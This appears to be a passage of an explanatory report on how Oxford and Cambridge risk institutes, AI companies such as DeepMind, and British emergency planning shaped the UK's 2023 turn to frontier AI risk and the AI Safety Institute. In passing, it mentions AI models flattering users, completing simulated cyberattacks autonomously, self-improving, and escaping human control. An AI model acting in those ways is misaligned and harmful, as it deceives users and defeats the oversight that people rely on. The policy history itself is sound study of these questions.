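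The part of FHI most directly relevant to policy had left by then. Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance programme there in 2017, which studied how governments and companies should handle powerful AI even if engineers managed to make it safe. It became FHI's largest team and moved out of the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Competition was an early concern at FHI. Bostrom and two colleagues had used a mathematical model of a race between developers to show that a winner-takes-all prize can push each team to choose speed over caution.

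Researchers from FHI, Cambridge and elsewhere also published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, after a workshop in Oxford. It described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and propaganda. Sunak's list of dangers in October 2023 was closer to this report than to *Superintelligence*. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper from which the summit took its vocabulary, had a lead author from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

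### Cambridge, and what the continent had

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They announced it with much publicity before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set it up and became its first executive director.

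CSER has treated AI as one danger among several. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* lists work on biological weapons and gene drives, and workshops at the Vatican that fed into the Pope's encyclical on climate change. According to the same page, CSER also helped to establish long-term AI safety as a field by co-organising a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. The effective-altruist movement helped to fund CSER, though the known sums are modest. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records just over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. The Leverhulme Trust, an old British research charity, gave far more, £10 million, for a separate Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, which opened in 2016 and worked with FHI.

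The continent had little on this scale. The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, which a Swedish financier set up in 2012, published a list of twelve risks to civilisation, including AI, with FHI in 2015. The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam dates only from 2021. Better-known continental organisations worked on other things. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, concentrates on current and near-term harms. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism when their followers turn to politics. It also criticises the "outsized resources" that both receive because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Ministers in London could find an academic to talk to about extinction an hour away by train, but in Berlin an expert on discrimination would have been easier to find.

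### Ten years on the edge of Whitehall

Researchers at these institutes had several routes into British central government. Sandberg names eight FHI members who spoke before Parliament, including Bostrom, Ord and Dafoe, and says FHI seconded several junior researchers to advise officials on technology policy. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at CSER sent to Parliament, explains how to define and classify extreme risks, including existential ones. CSER also answered the government's 2021 call for evidence on national resilience, and people from both universities wrote a report on that subject with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

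Ministers heard the warnings but at first did little about them. Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book at the United Nations in 2021, but he was talking about climate change. The National AI Strategy of the same year left catastrophic risk to its closing section. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen of Oxford gave evidence to the House of Commons science committee, and Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In its white paper that March, the government still called it premature to regulate the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

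British researchers had more success when they asked for something ministers already wanted. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits AI researchers with proposing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government announced in November 2017 to analyse the ethical and social effects of AI. The centre was meant to address the everyday risks of the time. Many of the people worried about AI in those years, including some who feared extinction, also pressed for work on bias and accountability, and the government took up those issues first.

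### From a technology fund to a safety institute

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ritchie and colleagues quote its original purpose, which was to ensure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable models. Ministers wanted a British stake in the technology that had produced ChatGPT. They modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, which had money, some independence from the usual procedures, and a chair from outside the civil service.

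In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build a machine that could outthink people and transform the world, that they did not know how to make it safe, and that they were making decisions for everyone without democratic control. He thought regulation might be necessary. "We are not powerless to slow down this race", he wrote, in a line that Ritchie and colleagues quote. In March he had also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The government must have known his views when it appointed him. With his appointment it turned the taskforce towards safety, and it later renamed the group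 the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Hogarth's appointment is the best single piece of evidence that someone in Downing Street had adopted the frontier-risk framing by June. It is weaker evidence of how they came to adopt it, because a prime minister who was already worried would look for a chair who shared that concern, and the critics' reports on the taskforce do not connect Hogarth with effective altruism.

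Hogarth recruited quickly. In the taskforce's first progress report, the UK government announced Yarin Gal, a machine-learning specialist at Oxford, as research director and said David Krueger of Cambridge would help plan the research before the summit. Matt Clifford, an investor who was organising the summit for Sunak, became vice-chair of the advisory board. Besides Yoshua Bengio, the board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, as AISI later recorded. Paul Christiano, an American researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, was also a member.

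In November the government converted the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state institute of its kind. Its mandate was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, mentions false but realistic content that could erode public trust, and attributes the fear of losing control of AI to "some experts". Sunak promised that the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, as Heale quoted him in *The Spectator*. Much of its later work has focused on security. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It was also studying how to make chatbots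 flatter their users less.

### What the critics documented

Two investigations appeared just before the summit. Politico published an article by Laurie Clarke with the headline "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", which later critics often cite. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit organisation, published a report on the taskforce's members and summarised it in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It gave particulars about four people:

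| Person | Role in 2023 | Ties that The Citizens reported |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and shared a home with its executive director; runs a research centre with money from the movement |
| David Krueger | Researcher working with the taskforce | About $2.3 million in grants from funders linked to the movement; mentored for 80,000 Hours, its careers service |
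| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | His institute in Montreal received about $10 million from Google, and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy through a grant that Krueger helped to secure |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair; Sunak's representative for the summit | The founders of DeepMind had invested in his company |

These ties are specific, and most are documented in public records. Open Philanthropy disclosed Christiano's relationship with its director when it announced the OpenAI grant. Christiano's research centre was also one of the taskforce's partners, so he had ties to both sides of a government arrangement. The Citizens reasonably asked how officials were handling such conflicts of interest, and reported that the department did not answer.

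The Citizens inferred the rest of its argument from the backgrounds of the people "driving the summit", which it said made clear why distant risks were on the agenda. But of its four examples, only Christiano and Krueger had close ties to effective altruism. Its complaints about Bengio and Clifford were mostly about Google and DeepMind, whose interests may differ from the movement's. It had no minutes, emails or witnesses to show that any of the four had persuaded a minister of anything. Sunak announced the summit in June, but the taskforce did not announce its advisers until September. Officials may well have consulted some of them earlier, but the two articles do not document it.

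The investigation also made the ties sound closer in places than they were. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the $2.3 million, although research grants of that kind normally pay for a laboratory's students, staff and computers. It described effective altruism as centred on earning money to give away, which is only one of the career paths the movement recommends. It also spent several paragraphs on Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate who financed parts of the movement with stolen money. His fraud is a good reason to ask who paid for AI safety research, but it has no bearing on whether the research is right.

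### How a small network reaches officials

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study of the network. It examines online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

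They illustrate the process with an imaginary American computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, discusses it on a forum, and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading the forum's research in her spare time. Later she notices that people from the same forum are influencing companies, universities, the press and politicians. The careers advice and grants move people with similar views into many organisations, where they keep talking to one another, so no one has to conspire.

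Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the research began when she was a graduate student and noticed a tightly knit group outside the mainstream but well placed to have influence. She wondered what Bankman-Fried's millions would do for it. Some of the money went to professors who used it to take a term off teaching and saw it as an ordinary grant. Ahmed also said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If that was common, the public record will understate the network's reach, and a lack of documented ties in Whitehall is weaker evidence that none existed.

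The theory fits the taskforce rather well. FHI started a group blog in 2006 that led to the forum LessWrong, where someone reposted the taskforce's first progress report in 2023. Another post, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, passed on the taskforce's appeal for recruits who could advance AI safety that year. An official who consulted Krueger, Christiano and Christiano's research centre would have seemed to be hearing from a Cambridge academic, a former OpenAI researcher and an independent testing organisation. But all of them had received money from the same movement or worked for its largest funder, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected sources.

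Jade Leung's career is the clearest example of this route. She was among the first members of Dafoe's programme at FHI, worked at OpenAI, and became AISI's chief technology officer. The route is still open. 80,000 Hours noted that a guest who discussed engineered pandemics on its podcast in January 2026 had since been seconded to the British government.

Ahmed thinks this influence has drawbacks. She told Hendrix that politicians who spend their limited time on speculative risks put off problems that already have proposed, testable solutions. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly argues that in 2023 fears for humanity's survival often overshadowed the harms that companies were already causing. It is hard to establish whether that happened in Britain, because in March 2023, before those fears took over, the government was already planning to leave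 such harms to existing regulators rather than legislate.

### Why officials might have hired them anyway

The taskforce needed people who could test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. In 2023 few people outside the AI companies had tried this, and many of those who had were funded by effective altruists, because hardly anyone else was paying for it. Hiring them was the quickest way to get the work done, regardless of one's view of Bostrom's philosophy. James Phillips argued in *The Spectator* that the taskforce faced a much harder job than the vaccine taskforce had. The government said it was recruiting "at start-up speed". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said that he would have expected such a body to go badly wrong, but that it ran its tests as fast as a start-up would. His company depends on good relations with AISI, which makes his praise weaker evidence.

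This defence is reasonable, but officials may still have taken on the field's assumptions along with its skills. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who fear existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual community, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a little evidence for this. None of the ten papers it checked cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its own main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. But a government institute that tests models itself, rather than relying on other people's papers, is a sensible response to this weakness.

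The network did not fill every post. The Citizens reported no tie to effective altruism for Gal, the research director. AISI's first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant, and the intelligence and security officials on the advisory board had their own reasons to care about weapons and cyberattacks. The eight-member panel that commented on the government's discussion paper for the summit included Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic about AI extinction. The panel was not responsible for the final text, but whoever chose its members evidently wanted to hear from both sides. Neither critics nor defenders of the movement have established what share of AISI's staff belonged to it.

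Leading scientists from outside the movement had also come to share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades on neural networks before he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio had built his reputation without Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed the March letter. These scientists were not wholly separate from the Oxford institute, since Russell had given the main lecture at a conference FHI hosted in 2013 and Bostrom's arguments were well known by 2023. But a lecture is weak evidence of where a scientist's opinions come from, and the scientists' warnings gave ministers better grounds for concern than a philosopher's thought experiment did.

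### Why the idea waited until 2023

The institutes were making their arguments long before the government took up extinction risk, so the timing is only weak evidence that they caused the change. FHI was eighteen years old when Sunak announced the summit, and *Superintelligence* had been out for nine years. If the arguments alone had been enough, the government could have changed course in 2014, or in 2018, when the House of Lords committee considered superintelligence and set it aside. FHI was also much stronger in 2019 than in 2023, when it had lost most of its researchers and was about to lose the rest.

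By June 2023, ChatGPT and then GPT-4, released in March, had let politicians see for themselves a machine that could do many kinds of mental work. Before that, they had to take philosophers' word that such a machine was possible. People with much more authority than the philosophers had also repeated their warning. The open letter appeared in March, Hinton resigned at the start of May, and later that month the company chiefs visited Sunak and the statement on extinction came out. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit a few days later. In a blog post, Sanchez Graells wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" the prime minister into action.

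The taskforce shows the effect of those weeks. In April ministers wanted it to build British capability and spread the use of AI, and by the end of June it had a chair who wanted to slow the race down. The institutes already had a stock of concepts and people trained to use them when the government needed both at short notice, though their arguments had not suddenly improved. Without FHI, CSER and their alumni, Sunak might still have held a summit, since the companies and the scientists would have frightened him anyway, but it is much harder to imagine him building AISI within five months.

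### The same network in Brussels

Comparison with the continent only partly supports the network as an explanation. Britain had the institutes and the turn towards extinction risk, while France and Germany had neither, but people from the same network also had access to the EU. Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and the Future of Life Institute opened an office in Brussels. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found CSER, sat on the High-Level Expert Group whose guidelines the Commission turned into the AI Act. *Activism by the AI Community* counts those guidelines among the achievements of AI researchers, but they hardly touched on the long term.

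A founder of the Cambridge centre took part in the Brussels discussions in 2018, but he was one of 52 participants, and the outcome was still a law about rights and products. A few people could have far more influence in London, because Sunak could choose the taskforce's chair and let him hire whom he liked. The United States also complicates an explanation based on these networks. It had more of the movement's money than Britain did, and most of the companies, but the order on AI that President Biden signed in the week of the Bletchley summit covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models.

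Appointments, grants and authorship show that people from these networks helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation* and to run AISI. The government's discussion paper for the summit also described loss of control much as Bostrom had. But the evidence on the decision in May and June points to AI developers rather than these networks. Sunak himself cited the developers, and according to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, advised him in person in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

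## What part did DeepMind and other AI companies play?

Google DeepMind was the only one of the three developers whose heads Sunak met in May 2023 to have its headquarters in London, and no city on the continent had a laboratory of the same rank. DeepMind's presence is therefore an obvious possible explanation for why Britain framed the risks of AI differently from its neighbours.

### A frontier laboratory in London

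Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They started with systems that learned to play games because, as Ritchie and colleagues explain, a game is a well-defined challenge in a closed environment. In 2011 Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" and said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Legg told TIME that he used to raise the risks of human-level AI with job candidates to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers".

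Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million and agreed as part of the deal to create a board to review the safety and ethics of its AI. British politicians paid little attention. DeepMind came up once in Parliament that year, in a House of Lords debate on research months after the sale, according to an essay on Britain's industrial approach to AI from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak later chose to chair the taskforce, asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it might still buy the company back.

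A company like DeepMind can influence a government even when it isn't lobbying. Only the developer can let officials examine a model before release, and its staff are among the few people who know how to test one. AISI hired researchers from both DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind also helped ministers boast that Britain came third in the world in AI, after the United States and China. The AI Now Institute's essay cites a calculation that, without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent. Any government would also hesitate to put jobs and investment at risk by quarrelling with the industry's best-known employer.

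These advantages help explain why ministers listened to Hassabis, but not what he told them. A company with the same advantages could have argued that AI was harmless.

### The meeting of 24 May 2023

AI executives had been talking to Downing Street for months before the meeting. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based mostly on anonymous interviews, describes the role of Henry de Zoete, an adviser who arrived in Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

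On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the cabinet room. According to a joint statement the UK government published that day, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government had therefore used the phrase "existential threats" six days before the extinction statement appeared. The joint statement listed mild remedies: safety measures, voluntary actions the laboratories were considering, and possible international work on safety and regulation. The executives also agreed to work with the new taskforce, whose tasks then still included helping the government improve public services.

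Later accounts differ on whether Sunak or the executives pressed the issue of risk. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, says it was a polite conversation about economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. It says he then invited them to a summit Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on earlier press reporting, write that the executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead a summit.

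In TIME's version, Sunak asked why the three men had signed the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety had not yet published it when they met. Sunak may have seen the text early, since the signatories must have agreed to it beforehand, or the sources may have merged two conversations after more than a year and a half. The joint statement does not resolve the matter. But if Dunn is right about the earlier briefings, it matters less who raised the subject that afternoon, because Sunak's concern may have come from some of the same companies.

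On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. He explained his interest in safety by saying "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers, including the most extreme.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, the AI developers closest to the French and German governments, wanted something different. They were small companies trying to catch up with American rivals, and strict rules for foundation models would have made that harder.

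Mistral, founded in April 2023, soon had a valuable lobbyist in Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was close to President Macron. O had called for more regulation in 2022, while still in office. In the summer of 2023, Mistral put him in charge of its relations with the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). He also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the company argued in its lobbying papers for rules on the uses of AI but not on the models themselves, and that the German government adopted this position.

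On 10 November these efforts helped halt the negotiations in Brussels. The Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models, including attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. France, Germany and Italy refused, under pressure from companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law.

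The companies gained a lot from the negotiations. Negotiators dropped many of the Parliament's proposed duties, such as checks on fundamental rights, and kept the heavier obligations only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable". But the final law still imposed the kind of binding duties on developers of the most capable models that the three governments had resisted. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, therefore went too far when it concluded that the companies had "captured" the process.

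The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before Mistral existed, so the company cannot be the reason the continent framed AI in terms of rights. Mistral and Aleph Alpha did give Paris and Berlin a commercial reason not to single out the most powerful models, in the same months that London was building a policy around those models. A background at DeepMind did not make someone favour strict rules, since Mensch had worked in its Paris office before he co-founded Mistral. The British government was also closer to Mistral on legislation than its warnings suggest, as its white paper in March had favoured regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

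### Did the companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation?

Some critics think the companies promoted distant dangers because it suited them. A law on biased hiring software would cost them money now, whereas a promise to study superintelligence costs little. If the danger lies in the future and only the developers understand it, a government will ask for their advice and put off legislation. If it does regulate, requiring expensive safety tests may hurt a newcomer more than it hurts Google.

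The best evidence for this view comes from Brussels. While executives in London were discussing existential threats, large technology companies were pressing the EU to limit its rules for foundation models and high-risk AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which draws on internal documents. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to meet senior European politicians, and by the Observatory's count, 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. On the day he met Sunak, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he took this back within days. The lobbying continued after the law passed. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers a later report that accuses mainly American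 companies of trying to weaken the code of practice on complying with the Act.

Several of the companies asked for regulation, which their defenders can cite, but these requests are not decisive evidence in their favour. A week before the Downing Street meeting, Altman urged American senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. Company employees also helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which recommended binding rules. Hassabis was still asking for oversight in July 2026, when he proposed a standards body for AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). However, a company can easily ask for a future law in general terms while opposing the one under consideration, and a licence can protect the companies that already have one.

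It is harder to explain Legg's warnings as an attempt to avoid regulation, because he made them in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up and no legislature was considering regulating it. The companies were also divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the British focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta had as much to lose from regulation as Google did, so Clegg should have welcomed the summit if talk of catastrophe was a convenient way to avoid regulation.

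The theory fits Britain particularly badly, because ministers were already planning to leave everyday harms to existing regulators, so there was no law for the companies to prevent. The companies may still have helped to keep policy light afterwards, as executives who sincerely fear a technology can also prefer the least burdensome oversight. They offered voluntary access to their models, Sunak accepted it, and he then argued that Britain should test models before it legislated.

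### Dependence

The AI Now Institute's essay explains the companies' influence without assuming that anyone was insincere. It argues that British governments had spent a decade talking about winning a global race in AI while relying on companies they did not control. DeepMind, their supposed national champion, belonged to Google, and had cited access to computing power as one reason for the sale. By early 2023 Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, behind Italy and Finland. It had ranked third in 2005. Many of its other AI firms depended on American investors. The essay concludes that Silicon Valley was setting the direction of AI in Britain, and warns that AISI might end up providing voluntary services to the largest companies.

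This could explain why Britain gave grave warnings but did not legislate. A government with no frontier model and little power over the firms that have one can still host a summit and test what those firms let it test. Dunn goes further and says that Sunak "had no choice" but to seek a role for Britain as a convener. TIME's account of the access agreement supports the general point. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request after they found that they could run their tests through a chat window and decided that they needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

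But continental Europe depended on American companies too. Germany and Italy relied on American models, and even Mistral accepted a €15 million investment from Microsoft in February 2024. The EU still passed a binding law, helped by a market of 450 million people that the companies did not want to leave. Britain was dependent and lacked a market of that size, which may explain why it chose a mild remedy. That does little to explain why Sunak worried about superintelligence, since a dependent government could just as well have held a friendly summit on jobs or medicine.

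### The same company, a different message

The companies' warnings, in the briefings and at the May meeting, came before Sunak announced the summit in June and were recent enough to explain why he acted in 2023 rather than 2018. The companies' role is also better documented than that of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. The record includes an official statement, Sunak's own explanation and the recollections of people who were there.

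Comparing Britain with other countries weakens the case that DeepMind shaped its approach. Two of the three executives in the cabinet room ran American companies and would have been welcome in London even without DeepMind. Altman was touring European capitals that week and met several other heads of government, none of whom responded by organising a summit on catastrophic risk. The United States had more frontier companies than Britain but took a broader approach. DeepMind's presence may have made Sunak more willing to listen, but its effect is difficult to separate from his own interest in technology.

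DeepMind's location did little to determine its message, since Hassabis's advice to government later changed while the company was still in London and he still ran it. In November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced him to the cabinet of Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had replaced Sunak. Dunn writes that Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, now presented it as a solution to the government's problems that would bring growth and make the state faster and more productive. Case recalled "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had been struggling with budget cuts and saw a way out. Hassabis may have held both views all along and answered the question each government was asking, in which case politicians' needs shaped his advice at least as much as his advice shaped policy.

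Cooperation on safety continued despite the new emphasis. The partnership that DeepMind and the government announced in December 2025 included research with AISI on how AI models reach decisions and how chatbots affect mental health, although Starmer's statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), was about energy bills and public services.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and its parent company's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California the year before, took over day-to-day control, and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* describes the change as a shift of power from London back to Silicon Valley. While this shift was under way, Hassabis again stressed the risks to a British prime minister's audience. On 1 December,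 after Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human instruction, Hassabis shared the warning and called human oversight essential, according to 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

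## Did Britain's emergency planning make it receptive to extreme risks?

COVID-19 probably did more than emergency planning to make Whitehall receptive to extreme risks, because it showed how badly the government's method for listing possible national disasters could fail. Officials had been publishing that list for fifteen years when AI executives began briefing Downing Street in early 2023. Ministers were used to reading the odds of a pandemic or a national blackout, which might well have made them quicker than ministers in neighbouring countries to listen to a warning about runaway AI. But the method leaves out most of what Bostrom and Ord worried about, and officials added AI to the list only after Sunak had announced his summit.

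### How the register works

The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate the chance that the risk will occur in the next five years, or two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. A chance below 0.2 per cent scores 1 and one above 25 per cent scores 5. Next, they rate the harm in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment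 methodology*, they score each area from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and the most severe consequences drive the overall impact score. Panels of experts from industry, universities and charities challenge the results before officials plot every risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

Entry 56 is a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The 2026 edition scores it 4 for likelihood, a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent over five years, and 5 for impact, the highest score. If the chance is the same every year, such a pandemic would happen about once every 20 to 100 years. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as it did in the 2023 edition. In that edition, the Cabinet Office estimated that about 1.34 million people would need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 would die, which is, at most, roughly one death for every 40 people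 who fall ill. Hospitals can plan for numbers like these, and businesses can work out how to cope with so many absent staff.

An AI catastrophe is much harder to place on the same grid. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance over a century comes to about 0.5 per cent over five years if the risk is spread evenly, which would score 2. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian article that uses the British assessment as a benchmark, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system in the next five years at 10 to 20 per cent. That would score 4, the same as the pandemic. The two estimates concern different events, since people could survive a loss of control, but neither rests on a historical record like those for floods or influenza. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that killed 840,000 people would get the same score as one that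 killed everybody. Officials would probably never score the second, because they remove the most extreme versions of a risk at the start.

### The failure over COVID-19

Before 2020 Whitehall was proud of this system. The official in charge of civil emergencies told a House of Lords committee that other governments saw it as a "gold standard", the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled in a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). A pandemic had been in the highest tier of risks for a decade, but planners had expected influenza. The 2017 register projected up to 100 deaths from other new infectious diseases. In the same debate, Arbuthnot put the death toll from COVID-19 at 211,000.

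The House of Lords set up the committee in October 2020, during the pandemic, to examine how the government assessed and planned for risks. Its members included Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER. The committee heard 85 witnesses and chose AI as one of its case studies. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), it sharply criticised the government's risk assessment as too secretive, poor at dealing with risks that set off other risks, and subject to "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". The committee also thought that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could give officials false confidence about which dangers to prioritise.

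This was close to what researchers on existential risk had been saying for years, but the committee did not adopt their main idea. Avin and colleagues had explained in evidence to the committee that an existential risk allows no meaningful recovery, so any response has to come before the loss. The committee defined extreme risk much more broadly, as any high-impact event that would damage many parts of society and stop the government from achieving its strategic objectives, which could include a long power cut. It mainly recommended general resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks whatever their cause. That is sensible for floods, cyberattacks and most pandemics, but it is little help against a catastrophe that nobody survives.

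In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the report. Rees was not satisfied, and said in the January 2023 debate that "we are still in denial" about a range of new "mega-threats" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). If he was right, the pandemic had not yet changed official attitudes very much, three years after it began and only months before the British turn.

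### *Future Proof*

Researchers on existential risk saw the pandemic as their chance. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises governments on extreme risks, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a plan for dealing with those risks. Eleven people wrote it, mostly from the centre, FHI and CSER. *Future Proof* compared the moment with the end of the Second World War, when Britain founded the National Health Service and helped to set up the United Nations. It argued that the world was living with "an unsustainably high level of extreme risk" (quoted in Axios, *The world needs a chief risk officer*, 2021). Its proposals covered biological threats, AI and how government managed risk in general.

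This approach suited officials better than Bostrom's philosophy did. They only had to agree that Britain had been badly prepared for one rare disaster and might be badly prepared for the next, and they could do so without accepting that future generations outweigh the living or that a machine might develop goals of its own. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, makes equally practical proposals, such as annual meetings at which chief risk officers from different countries would compare their assessments. Ord and Dannreuther found "grounds for optimism" in the government's new attention to extreme risks, a more hopeful reading than Rees's.

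Several people connected with *Future Proof* worked on AI policy in 2023, including Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Jade Leung, of AISI. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office by 2021, according to the author notes in *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021). A week after the report came out, Matt Clifford, who later organised the AI summit for Sunak, interviewed three of its authors on his podcast about how governments could reduce catastrophic risk. They talked mostly about biosecurity, according to the episode notes (TIB, *Future Proof*).

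Clifford, who organised the summit, had therefore heard the case for planning against extreme risks long before ChatGPT, from people who made it professionally. An interview does not prove that they persuaded him, and he had plenty of other reasons to take an interest in AI. More importantly, this route into government depended on the network around Oxford and Cambridge. The same institutes helped produce *Future Proof*, which used the pandemic to make an old argument more concrete. This makes it difficult to count emergency planning as a cause separate from those institutes.

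### How AI entered the register

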